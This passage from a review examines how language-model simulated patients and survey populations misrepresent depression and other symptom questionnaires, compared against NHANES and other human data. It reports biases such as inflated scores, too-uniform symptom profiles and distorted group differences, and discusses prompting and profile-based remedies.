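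The life events are real, but each patient is a composite. Li's team took symptoms from one person's diagnostic interview, personality and manner of speaking from another's counselling sessions, and history from a third person's posts. They matched the sources on demographics, symptoms and personality, producing 3,258 profiles with an average of 88 possible histories each. This method assumes that events affect symptoms in similar ways in people with similar profiles. But one person may recover from a break-up in a week while another with the same symptoms takes months, so the assumption would have to be tested in human studies.

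One of the team's main scores compares the average meaning of an agent's answers with the average meaning of real patients' statements. Averaging removes the order of the answers, so the score would be the same if an agent's symptoms improved before a crisis and worsened afterwards. Six clinical researchers checked 30 of the profiles and found no fundamental conflicts between events and symptoms. This is evidence that the histories are coherent, but not that the agents' reactions have realistic timing or size.

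### Bad news in Smallville

The effect of a sudden misfortune should be easier to detect in an agent's answers than the effect of six ordinary workdays. *Modelling the impact of environmental and social determinants on mental health* proposes placing generative agents in virtual towns, changing conditions such as access to mental health services, and asking the agents to complete symptom questionnaires. In a 2026 preprint, researchers tried a version of this with characters from Smallville, the simulated town that Park's group built.

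On the fourth simulated day, the researchers added bad news to six characters' memory streams. Maria Lopez learned that her mother was in critical condition after a ruptured brain aneurysm, and Jane Moreno that her father had had a stroke. Isabella Rodriguez's café faced insolvency, John Lin was under investigation at work, Klaus Mueller had to leave his student housing, and Ayesha Khan's college put her scholarship on hold. The researchers tracked the characters' answers to each item of the PHQ-9 and the Kessler Psychological Distress Scale (K10) and compared them with the answers of characters who had received no bad news.

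This comparison can show whether the news changed the characters' answers, but not whether the answers changed as much as people's would, because the item-by-item charts contain no human data. The charts also end on the fifth day, one day after the news, so they cannot show recovery. A test of recovery would have to follow the agents for weeks and compare them with people who had experienced similar events.

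The questionnaires are also poorly suited to such a short period. The PHQ-9 covers the last two weeks, and *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025) explains that the K10 covers the past 30 days. By the fifth day, a character has had at most two bad days because of the news. If she had no symptoms before and answers the PHQ-9 literally, she cannot go above "several days" on any item, so her total cannot exceed 9, the top of the mild range. A higher total would mean the agent was answering as if the question were about today. Real people may do this too, which is another reason to compare the agents' answers with human ones. A daily mood scale such as the PANAS would avoid the problem.

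Because only six characters were affected, the group's average rises by half a point if one of them moves from "not at all" to "nearly every day" on an item. Each character also received a different event, so a strong reaction could be due to the event, the character's persona or chance. Running the same character many times, with and without the news, would help separate these explanations.

*Perceived life events and presentation of depression symptoms* (2026) found that stressful events were consistently related to the overall severity of depression, both between people and within the same person over time. The researchers concluded that events do not determine which symptoms someone has. A realistic simulation should therefore not give every bereaved character one set of symptoms and every indebted character another. Language models risk doing this because they are trained on many stories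 in which grief causes tears and debt causes sleepless nights.

The characters' behaviour raises further doubts. In one published conversation about a Valentine's Day party, Maria mentions that she may have to do less because her mother is in hospital. She then says she wants to keep the creativity going and suggests another planning meeting for the following Wednesday. This resembles the excessive agreeableness that Park's group noticed in the original characters. But people also hide distress, so one cheerful conversation does not prove that Maria is unrealistic. The program records everything she does, so researchers could check whether she sleeps worse, visits the hospital or misses work in the following days.

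## Levels of distress in simulated populations

Researchers can use national health surveys to test whether a simulated population is as distressed as the real one, a comparison the Smallville experiment lacked. This matters to anyone who would use persona agents to estimate how many people need treatment.

### An early test with mood and personality scales

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 104 items from measures including the PANAS, an aggression questionnaire and a Big Five inventory. The models answered as 150 invented characters, each described in a few sentences, and as 1,000 real people from a British personality survey, described mostly by demographic facts such as age, occupation and income.

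When the models played these demographic personas, their answers were inconsistent on most subscales. Internal consistency measures how closely answers to a scale's items agree, and researchers usually want it to reach .70. GPT-4 reached this level on only four of 13 subscales and GPT-3.5 on three. GPT-4 reached it on all 13 when it played the invented characters, perhaps because their descriptions contained more about how they think and behave.

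The demographic personas also gave flattering answers, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism. The models' errors were larger for more neurotic people, which is almost inevitable if a model makes nearly everyone calm. Petrov and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning was partly responsible. They compared only the Big Five scores with those of the real people, so the study does not show whether the simulated moods were at the right level. But its results suggest that simulated populations will be too cheerful.

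### Four points too high

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) found the opposite for depression. The audit used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, inexpensive models that someone might choose for thousands of simulations. Stronger models have appeared since. Each persona had one of 120 combinations of race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status. Half of the prompts presented these facts like a clinician's intake form, and half as a self-description, such as "I make less than $35,000 a year and I am on Medicaid" (public health insurance for people with low incomes). Each model answered every prompt 30 times, for a total of 28,800 sets of answers.

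The models had instructions to answer according to how likely symptoms are for such a person in the US population. They filled in the PHQ-8, the GAD-7 and the AUDIT-C, a three-question alcohol screen, using only the questionnaires' names and formats. Keough compared the PHQ-8 scores with scores from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) from 2005 to 2018, weighted to represent US adults. The GAD-7 and AUDIT-C answers had no such benchmark.

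Half of the personas were transgender, compared with under 1% of adults, so the main comparison uses only cisgender personas (those whose gender matches their sex at birth).

| PHQ-8 | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.98 | 6.99 |
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10 or more (positive screen) | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| 20 or more (included above) | 0.6% | None |

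The average was about 4 points too high, and it was too high in each of the 36 combinations of model and demographic group that Keough could check. The survey figure of 7.5% is plausible, since the telephone survey of nearly 200,000 adults described earlier found 8.6%.

A model's error in the average score can differ greatly from its error in the share of adults who screen positive. DeepSeek-V3's average was 4.8 points too high, but 9.4% of its simulated adults screened positive, which is close to the real share. This happened because it gave 87% of them a score between 5 and 9. It gave only 3.7% a score of 4 or below, while three quarters of real adults score in that range. Gemini 3 Flash's average was off by less, 3.3 points, but 23.6% of its simulated adults screened positive. A planner's choice between these two models would therefore depend on whether they checked only prevalence or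 only the average.

Someone reading the cases one at a time would probably not notice any of this. A diagnosis of major depression requires low mood or loss of interest on more than half the days, and 97.3% of the simulated cases with a score of 10 or more met that rule. If the models had distributed the same points among the symptoms at random, about 90% would have met it. But no clinicians reviewed the cases, and this rule is only one of the things they would check.

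### How avoiding "not at all" raises both figures

In NHANES, 74.8% of answers to PHQ-8 items were "not at all", compared with 33.5% in the simulation. The models also chose "nearly every day" less often than people did (0.9% of answers versus 3.9%). Because most real answers are at the bottom of the scale, avoiding both ends raises the total score.

Suppose a model reproduces the answers of 100 people exactly, except that it changes half of each person's "not at all" answers to "several days", which adds one point for each changed answer.

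| People | Real answers to the eight items | Real total | Simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Eight "not at all" | 0 | 4 |
| 37 | Six "not at all", two "several days" | 2 | 5 |
| 15 | Four "not at all", four "more than half the days" | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | Eight "more than half the days" | 16 | 16 |

The average rises from 3.2 to 6.2, and the share with scores from 5 to 9 rises from 15% to 37%. The share who screen positive rises from 8% to 23% because the 15 people just below the cut-off now reach it. The model's only error is failing to record absent symptoms as absent. It adds no serious symptoms and still ranks the four groups correctly.

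The same arithmetic explains most of the error in the audit. The simulated adults gave about 3.3 fewer "not at all" answers per questionnaire than real adults, and every other answer scores at least one point higher.

The agents' tendency to avoid the ends of a scale may also explain why Petrov and colleagues did not find excess distress. This tendency hardly moves the average when people's answers cluster near the middle, as they often do for personality, but it can only raise the average on a symptom scale, where the typical answer is zero.

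It is less clear why the models avoid the ends of the scale. They may generally tend to choose middle options, or they may have learned how a mildly depressed person fills in the questionnaire and reproduce those answers for almost every persona. Keough found the same avoidance on the GAD-7 and the AUDIT-C, which fits a general tendency, but the study's design cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

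### How much depends on the comparison

The instructions used the terms "Clinical Simulation Engine" for the model and "Standardized Patient" for the person. These terms could reasonably lead a model to simulate someone in a clinic, and clinic patients score higher than people in household surveys. Keough estimated from published figures that primary-care patients average 4.6 to 5.6, which would reduce the simulated adults' excess to 1.4 to 2.4 points. A US internet panel averaged about 6.4, 0.6 points below the simulated adults, though people who volunteer for such panels tend to report more depression than the general population.

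The prompts written as self-descriptions gave scores only 0.32 points lower than the intake forms. But both versions came with the same clinical instructions, so this comparison does not show what the scores would be without them. Rerunning the audit with instructions that never mention patients would be easy and would help show this.

The excess is about a point smaller in each group when compared with newer NHANES data, but it does not disappear in any. The average NHANES score had risen to 3.97 by 2021–2023, partly because participants now answered on a computer instead of to an interviewer, which makes people more willing to admit symptoms.

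The unusual shape of the simulated distribution is harder to attribute to the choice of comparison group. The standard deviation of scores is 3.94 for real adults, 1.65 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.11 for GPT-4o-mini. However, the other two models varied about as much as people do, and the design encourages narrow distributions because it collects 30 answers to one prompt rather than answers from 30 people with different jobs, illnesses and families. Keough therefore makes no claim about whether the models could reproduce human variance. The narrowness is still relevant to anyone who builds a silicon sample from a few demographic facts, as is common.

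In the audit, two answers to the same prompt fell into different severity bands about a third of the time. In a simulated population, where each answer represents a different person, that rate is close to the real one, since two randomly chosen US adults would fall into different bands about 38% of the time. The same variation would be a serious problem if a clinic recorded one of the answers as a patient's result.

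### Which group differences grow and which disappear

If every group's score were too high by the same amount, the differences between groups would stay the same. The simulated populations reproduced the difference between women and men, but not the differences by income or race.

| Difference in average PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Low minus high socioeconomic status | 2.02 | 4.75 |
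| Women minus men | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Black minus white | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus white | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus white | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The simulated low-income adults averaged 9.7, just below the cut-off for a positive screen. In the survey, about two thirds of low-income adults scored 4 or below.

Avoiding "not at all" cannot explain this widening. Richer people give that answer more often, so in the invented population above, avoiding it would add more points to a richer group's score than to a poorer group's, and the gap would narrow. The models must also link low income to depression more strongly than the two are linked in the survey.

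Part of the exaggeration comes from the persona's wording. It mentions Medicaid, which people can qualify for through disability, and low-income adults on Medicaid score higher than those who are not. When Keough used survey participants who matched both parts of the description, their average was 5.52 instead of 4.25. The real gap would then be about 3.3 points, and the simulated gap would be less than one and a half times as large instead of more than twice.

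The racial comparison has a similar weakness, so it is hard to say that the models got it wrong. The simulation gives Black and white personas the same mix of incomes, but Black adults in the United States have lower incomes on average. If the share of adults with low rather than high incomes were 16 percentage points larger among Black adults, the survey's gap between low- and high-income adults would be enough to produce the whole difference of 0.33. A simulated difference near zero could then be correct for people with equal incomes. Researchers would have to settle this by comparing the simulation with survey figures adjusted for income, or by giving the personas a realistic mix of incomes. Anyone who used the current simulated population to study racial disparities would still miss a difference that exists among real adults.

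DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini gave Black personas scores about 0.2 points higher than white personas, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 gave them scores 0.4 and 0.6 points lower.

### Transgender personas and the missing benchmark

Simulated transgender women averaged 10.1, compared with 7.4 for cisgender women. Transgender men averaged 9.9, compared with 6.6 for cisgender men. All four models gave transgender personas higher scores, but the difference ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini 3 Flash. All 16 scores of 20 or more in the audit came from transgender personas.

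At most one of these models can be close to the truth, and no national data can show which. The National Health Interview Survey gave the PHQ-8 to 27,651 adults in 2022 and also asked about gender identity that year, but the government has not released a file with both sets of answers, and it dropped the gender questions in 2025. NHANES has released no data on gender identity. Another federal survey combined the PHQ-8 with a gender identity question in only one state, in one year.

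Keough argues that smaller studies of transgender people recruit mainly through gender-affirming care and advocacy networks, and so probably overrepresent people in distress. These studies therefore neither confirm nor refute the simulated gap. The audit also had no nonbinary personas. It would be a mistake to substitute simulated figures for the missing data, since the choice of model alone can change the answer by more than 5 points.

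### Exaggerated differences in opinion surveys

Other simulated surveys have shown similar distortions. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a September report from the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of that report, adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and that almost all of them gave the same answer to some questions. According to Pew, earlier studies also found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

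Too little variation within groups can produce both near-universal answers and exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose two groups have average PHQ-8 scores of 8 and 11. If scores within each group vary as much as they do among US adults, roughly 35% of the first group and 65% of the second will score 10 or more. If they vary only as much as DeepSeek-V3's scores do, the shares will be about 18% and 82%. The difference in prevalence more than doubles, even though the averages are the same.

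Models do not always exaggerate, as the racial results in Keough's audit suggest. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or compressed the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, a baseline that was also more accurate than the digital twins of individuals. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, groups that a health survey often most needs to describe well.

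### When the persona is an interview

A persona made of four demographic facts gives a model little reason to answer "not at all", but a person's own account of their life might. *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles* (Chiappone, Marocco and Milano, 2026) tested personas based on such accounts with 26 Italian adults. Each participant answered 29 open-ended interview questions in writing, which took about 30 to 40 minutes, and completed two questionnaires on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and two on autism. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3 then read each interview, inferred a psychological profile and filled in the questionnaires as that person.

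The simulated answers closely matched the human ones on both ADHD questionnaires and one of the two autism questionnaires. They matched less well on the other, the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, particularly on its questions about attention to detail. GPT-4o was more accurate than Qwen3 and more consistent across repeated simulations.

Chiappone and colleagues also wanted to know whether models could simulate people with few or no neurodivergent traits, since someone who denies a difficulty in an interview may still not choose the lowest option on a questionnaire. The close match on three of the four questionnaires is encouraging, because a model that added symptoms to everyone as freely as those in Keough's audit should have missed by a wide margin.

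The evidence is thin, however. The sample was small, and most participants were women recruited through universities and social media. The study's baseline was random answering, which is much easier to beat than the average human answer. ADHD and autism are lasting conditions that an interview can cover well, whereas a PHQ-8 score depends on the last two weeks. Because the two studies used different models, questionnaires and instructions, the interviews may not be the only reason for the better match. A fairer test would simulate the same people's PHQ-8 answers twice, once from demographics and once from an interview.

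### What a planner would get wrong

Suppose a health department uses the audit's simulated adults to plan services for a city of 100,000 adults. It would expect about 18,200 to screen positive for depression, when the national rate implies about 7,500. Depending on which of the four models it used, the estimate could range from 9,400 to 23,600. The department would also expect nobody to score 20 or more, although about 600 people would. It would therefore plan too many places for people with moderate symptoms and none for those who need help most urgently.

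Subtracting the excess would not fix the plan. DeepSeek-V3's scores are so close together that lowering them all by 5 points would make the average about right but leave almost nobody above the cut-off. A correction fitted to the whole population would also leave the differences between groups wrong. Low-income neighbourhoods would still seem to need a larger share of the services than they do. The department might also not notice if people there had trouble getting appointments, because the models in Ratto's study erased group differences in access to services on some questions.

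Even a correct total would leave open which symptoms people have at a given level of severity, which *The Average Patient* (2026) examines.

The department could also overestimate what a programme would achieve. The typical simulated adult scores 7, so a course on sleep and stress could appear to lower most people's scores by 3 points. But half of real adults score 2 or less, so their scores cannot fall by 3.

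## Differences between simulated patients of equal severity

People with the same PHQ-9 score can have different symptoms. One person with a score of 12 sleeps badly and has lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate. A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Some of the nine come in opposite forms, such as sleeping too little or too much. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, count roughly 1,000 qualifying combinations, some of which share no symptoms.

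The symptoms also differ in their risk factors, their course and how much they impair daily life. In *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment of Psychosocial Functioning*, Fried and Nesse (2014) surveyed 3,703 depressed outpatients about 14 symptoms and about impairment in areas of life such as work and close relationships. In *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, Fried (2015) argues that an unweighted total wrongly treats symptoms as interchangeable. Trainee counsellors therefore need simulated patients who differ in more than severity.

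### Comparing respondents with the same total

Keough's simulated adults answered "not at all" less often than real adults, but they also had higher total scores, and people with higher totals give that answer less often anyway. *The Average Patient* removes the difference in totals by comparing each simulated respondent only with real people who have the same total score, a method called matched totals.

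The main measure is diversity, the expected distance between two respondents with the same total:

diversity at total t = average of (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + ... + |x₉ − y₉|)

Here x and y are two randomly chosen respondents who both have total t, and the subscripts are question numbers. Suppose Mara and two other students each score 9. Mara answers "nearly every day" (3) for sleep, fatigue and concentration and "not at all" (0) for the rest. The second student answers 3 for low mood, loss of interest and worthlessness and 0 for the rest. The third answers "several days" (1) to all nine questions. The distance between Mara and the second student is 18, and between Mara and the third it is 12. If everyone with a total of 9 answered like the third student, diversity would be zero.

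The PHQ-9 captures only part of the variety among patients. For example, one question covers both sleeping too little and sleeping too much, so two people with opposite sleep problems can give the same answer.

### The average-patient hypothesis

The researchers attribute the uniformity of simulated patients to models answering each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. For instance, a model told that it has moderate depression might answer "more than half the days" (2) to all nine questions. Each answer seems reasonable for a moderately depressed person, but the total is 18, well above the moderate band of 10 to 14. The same rule gives 9 for mild depression, at the top of its band, and 27 for severe depression, the highest possible score.

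The hypothesis allows some deviation. If a model departs from its typical answer to each question at most 5% of the time, its answers will total exactly 18 in at least 55% of its responses (1 − 9 × 0.05). Two of its responses will differ by no more than 2.7 points on average.

In the experiments, the typical totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe depression. The prediction was close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of responses to the three milder labels scored above the stated band.

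A model might instead read "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually goes with a score of at least 10. To test this, the researchers described only how much the person's problems affected daily life, without naming a severity. With the description for mild depression, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 still had median totals of 12 and 13, so the word "mild" is not the only cause of scores this high. But the researchers chose the descriptions themselves and did not check what real people with such difficulties score.

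### How much a persona can tell the model

The answers of simulated patients can differ for two reasons. Their personas may contain different information, or the model may answer the same persona differently each time. The researchers call the resulting limit an information budget:

variety of whole answer sheets ≤ information passed from persona to answers + randomness of the single answers

All three quantities are in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and n bits are a choice among 2ⁿ. A persona that names one of four severities carries at most 2 bits. If the model always gave the same answers for the same persona, a researcher who simulated 10,000 such patients would get at most four different answer sheets. A description drawn from a set of 400 clients carries up to 8.6 bits, which is enough for every client to answer differently if the model uses the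 information.

The tested models added little randomness of their own. At a given severity, their answers to a question had an average entropy (a measure of unpredictability, also in bits) of 0.29 to 0.73, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for people with the same totals. Over nine questions, this is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets per severity for the models, and at most about 1,300 to 12,500 for people. These estimates are rough because each rests on only 50 questionnaires per severity.

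### Seventeen models and nine sets of human answers

The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models. Each model completed every questionnaire 400 times with a one-line persona that named a severity, and 50 times as an ordinary adult. In half of the 400 runs, the prompt also included a warning that such questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration. For the PHQ-9, the main human data came from 41,714 US adults in NHANES, the survey Keough used.

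The table compares simulated respondents with people who had the same totals. The values are medians across the models with enough responses in each band.

| PHQ-9 total | Symptoms reported, people | Symptoms reported, models | Diversity, people | Diversity, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 10–14 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 20–27 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

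The models spread the same number of points over more symptoms than people do, so each symptom is less intense. At totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to 0% to 4.5% of questions, compared with 10% to 15% for people. Almost every simulated respondent in this range reported all eight symptoms other than thoughts of death or self-harm, while only about half of real respondents did.

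The pattern was similar on other questionnaires. The ranges below cover the models, and the human percentages are medians at the models' totals.

| Questionnaire and people | How many times less varied the models were | All symptoms reported, people | All symptoms reported, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9), US adults | 3.5–11.2 | 25% | 40–86% |
| Depression (PHQ-9), older patients in rural China | 3.2–8.2 | 22% | 31–89% |
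| Anxiety (GAD-7), US adults | 3.9–10.7 | 45% | 71–100% |
| General distress (K6), US adults | 2.5–10.0 | 63% | 83–100% |
| Physical symptoms (PHQ-15), UK adults | 2.1–5.4 | 41% | 2–58% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms (OCI-R), UK adults | 2.0–4.2 | 51% | 5–98% |
| Post-traumatic symptoms (ITQ), UK adults | 1.5–4.3 | 74% | 81–100% |
| Post-traumatic symptoms (PCL-5), Greek women after caesareans | Too few shared totals | 14% | 15–77% |
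| Eating disorder symptoms (EDE-Q), Mexican adults | 2.7–5.5 | 18% | 71–100% |

Reporting all nine symptoms seems to be rare among patients in treatment as well as people in household surveys. The Chinese sample consisted of 2,359 people with depression and high blood pressure in a treatment trial. They reported all nine symptoms even less often than US survey respondents with the same total scores (2.5% versus 5.0%). However, they were all at least 60 and doctors asked them the questions, so they may not represent patients elsewhere.

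Results from the PHQ-15 and OCI-R, the two questionnaires on which some models seldom reported every symptom, also fit the hypothesis. The typical answer for an uncommon symptom is "not at all", so a model that follows typical answers should leave it out. On the PHQ-15, simulated respondents reported fainting in 21% of cases, while 76% of people with the same total scores did. They also underreported pain during intercourse and, on the OCI-R, hoarding. A trainee who practised with these patients would see nearly all the typical symptoms but few uncommon ones.

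The researchers also trained a classifier to tell real from simulated answers with the same total. Given one of each on the PHQ-9, with totals from 15 to 24, it would pick out the real one 68% to 86% of the time. But a similar classifier could distinguish the Chinese patients from US respondents 78% of the time, so differences in age, country and setting can be as easy to detect as the difference between people and models. The models' low diversity is stronger evidence that the simulations are unrealistic, since the Chinese patients were also several times more varied than the models.

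### Which symptoms go together

Diversity depends only on how often respondents give each answer to each question, so it does not measure the links between symptoms. The researchers measured these links separately. At each total, they subtracted the group's average answer to each question and correlated the remainders, which gave 36 correlations between pairs of symptoms. They then checked how closely each group's correlations resembled those of the whole NHANES sample.

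| PHQ-9 answers | Resemblance to NHANES (1 = same pattern) |
|---|---|
| Real respondents, in samples matched to each model's size and totals | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| Models | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| Artificial answers with the models' answer frequencies but no further links | −0.02 to 0.35 |
| Models with random noise added until they vary as much as people | 0.01 to 0.12 |

The models reproduced some of the human pattern, but 16 of the 17 fell short of the matched human samples. Among people with the same total score, sleep problems tend to accompany fatigue, and poor concentration tends to accompany milder low mood or loss of interest. Both links were weaker in the models' answers. As the last row shows, adding randomness makes patients differ more from one another but removes most of the remaining structure, so it is a poor remedy. Changing the sampling temperature had little effect in any case, at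 least for GPT-4o-mini.

In *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*, presented at a 2026 workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, Shen and Han also compared simulated patients' PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers with US survey data. According to *The Average Patient*, they gave four open-weight models personas that specified a severity. The simulated answers were highly internally consistent, but most PHQ-9 questions showed differential item functioning, meaning that people and models with the same overall level of depression gave different average answers to the question. The answers also failed a test of scalar invariance, which checks whether a given level of depression produces the same answers in both groups, so a simulated score of 12 may not indicate the same level of depression as a human score of 12.

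High internal consistency can be misleading when simulated patients are too uniform. If a model answered every question with 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe depression, internal consistency would be perfect because each answer would predict all the others, but the answers would contain no more information than the severity label. Real people sometimes report a rare symptom strongly and a common one weakly. All 17 models in the larger study produced fewer of these reversals than people with the same total scores.

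Shen and Han's tests compare average answers, so they leave open how much individual patients differ, which the diversity measure addresses.

### People who pretend to be ill

Perhaps anyone who imitates a patient, whether model or human, exaggerates in this way. Psychologists study human imitation by asking healthy people to feign a disorder. The researchers used a public dataset by Boskovic and Giromini in which university students filled in the PCL-5, a list of 20 post-traumatic symptoms. Sixty-nine students had been injured, mostly psychologically. Another 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. The remaining 39 were uninjured but were told to feign an injury to get a tuition deduction, and assured that "no one would ever find out".

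At the same total scores, feigning students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students (95% interval 0.75 to 1.03), and uninjured students who answered honestly did so 0.99 times as often. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. People answer "not at all" to many questions, whether they are ill, pretending or well. The honest, uninjured students came closest to the injured ones without imitating anyone, so the models' failure seems to have more to do with how people normally fill in questionnaires than with poor acting.

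The models also responded differently than the students did to the instruction to feign. Feigning students' totals were no higher than those of injured students, but 15 of the 17 models gave higher totals when feigning than when playing a genuine patient, and answered "extremely" more often. GPT-5-mini, when allowed to reason before answering, instead answered like an uninjured student.

This comparison has the weakest data in the study. Because the LLMs' totals were high, each LLM's 60 responses were matched to only 14 to 24 injured students, some of whom were used many times. The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Feigning students gave 3.2 percentage points fewer "not at all" answers than matched injured students, and the LLMs gave 3.6 to 14.1 points fewer. In percentage points, only one LLM's shortfall was clearly larger than the feigning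 students'. Ratios are probably fairer, because injured students with very high totals give so few "not at all" answers that an LLM can't fall many points below them. A statistical model that adjusted for the total and the question also put every LLM further from the injured students than the feigning students were. In that analysis, the feigning students also said "not at all" slightly too rarely.

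### What better prompts and larger models change

The researchers tried several changes to the one-line persona with seven of the models. They also tested two published persona sets: TalkDep, which has 12 detailed depression patients written with clinicians' help, and CACTUS, which has 400 counselling intake forms.

| Persona | PHQ-9 diversity, as a share of people's | Totals in the stated band |
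|---|---|---|
| One line naming a severity | 16% | 39% |
| Also says that people differ | 29% | 48% |
| Also gives a biography | 23% | 47% |
| A target total instead of a severity | 35% | 68% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% | 83% |
| TalkDep | 41% | No band stated |
| CACTUS | 39% | No band stated |

The second prompt stated that most people with depression have some of the problems "not at all" and told the model to answer as one specific person, not as an average. At total scores from 15 to 24, the typical model still answered "not at all" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 6.5%, but a classifier then distinguished its answers from human ones more easily than before. Gemini may have answered "not at all" for symptoms that people with such scores usually have.

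The biography gave a name, age, occupation and source of stress but no symptoms, and it hardly increased the diversity of the simulated patients. Real answer sheets increased it most, probably because they show which symptoms a person has and lacks, but the median diversity still reached only about half the human level.

CACTUS is a fairer test than the one-line persona because it describes 400 different people. Studies of real patients often count distinct symptom profiles, as *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* does with data from a trial that enrolled 4,041 outpatients. By a similar count, 43% to 68% of the CACTUS clients' PHQ-9 answer sheets were distinct, depending on the model, compared with 97% to 98% among real people with the same total scores. The persona descriptions contain enough information to give every client a different answer sheet,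 so the answers left out much of that information.

Each TalkDep persona lists four key symptoms, and the models nearly always reported these. Their reporting of unlisted symptoms depended on severity. Maya, one of the mildest patients, reported only 7% of her unlisted symptoms in the typical model, compared with 27% for people with the same total score. Severely depressed patients such as Elena reported all of theirs, compared with 91% for people with Elena's total score. When a persona doesn't mention a symptom, the models apparently give the typical answer for that persona's severity.

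The persona's effect on suicidal thoughts was much larger. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, 42% of real respondents reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the ninth question, compared with 84% to 100% of simulated patients with one-line personas. The rate was 32% to 72% with TalkDep personas and 0% to 20% with CACTUS personas. A trainee could therefore learn to expect such thoughts from almost every depressed patient or from hardly any, depending on the software's personas.

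Larger models did not reliably produce more varied patients. In the GPT-4.1 family, diversity at total scores from 15 to 24 fell from 2.3 for the smallest model to 0.9 for the largest. In the GPT-4o family, the larger model produced more varied patients. None of the 52 combinations of model and persona or setting exceeded 57% of human diversity.

When the models reasoned before answering, most of their totals fell in the stated band, but they still reported too many symptoms. For GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of totals in the band rose from about half to between 87% and 99%, presumably because reasoning let them add up their answers and adjust them. But at totals from 15 to 24, these models still reported all nine symptoms in 88% to 99% of responses, whereas roughly a quarter of people with those totals do. The study did not include the strongest models now available,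 so it cannot show whether they share this pattern.

### Interviews with simulated patients

A questionnaire might produce uniform answers that would not appear in conversation. The researchers therefore had seven models play patients in a short clinical interview, with one question for each PHQ-9 symptom. Another model then read each transcript and filled in the PHQ-9 for the patient.

Simulated patients given only a severity level were just as uniform in conversation. For each patient model, the rater found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5% of interviews. Among real survey respondents with the same total scores, the share with all eight was 49% to 85%. Five graduate students without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts and found all eight symptoms in each of the 14 that came from these patients.

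The most successful remedy was to give the model a real person's symptoms. The researchers took answer sheets from NHANES and privately told five models how often the patient had each symptom, so the models only had to put the symptoms into words. The diversity of the rated answers rose from 0.4–1.0 to 3.3–4.9, about half to two thirds of the diversity in the original profiles. The rated answers also correlated with the original ones at .70 to .83.

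The remaining errors were mostly overestimates. The raters recognised every symptom that a patient was supposed to have, but also found about 15% of those the patient was supposed to lack. The graduate students rated symptoms meant to occur on "several days" as too frequent in 75% of cases, and the model rater did so in 91% of the same cases. The patients' wording therefore probably explains part of this error, and the model rater adds to it.

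Researchers who cannot use real people's answers can sample profiles from a statistical model instead. The team fitted older NHANES data with a graded response model, which treats each answer as depending on one underlying level of depression. The sampled profiles were as varied as those of later NHANES respondents, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The sampled profiles also worked about as well as the real ones in interviews. But because the model has only one underlying trait, it does not capture the extra links between particular symptoms, such as poor sleep and fatigue.

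Safety filters can also remove simulated patients' answers. The cloud platform's filter removed Llama 3.3's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts in 79% of its interviews with a stated severity. In a separate test, it blocked even denials that repeated the question's wording. A developer might mistake these missing answers for a patient's reluctance to talk.

### Testing an assessment tool on uniform patients

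Companies and researchers use simulated patients to test software that interviews people and assesses symptoms. The study's researchers treated their own interviewer and model rater as the software being tested, to see how uniform patients affect such a test.

Simulated patients with a real profile lacked 18.8% of the eight symptoms on average. The software judged correctly whether a symptom was present in 96% to 98% of cases. A program that always reported every symptom would be right 81% of the time, so accuracy on these patients distinguishes the software from such a program. In patients with only a stated severity, the raters found almost no absent symptoms, so always reporting every symptom would be as accurate as using the software.

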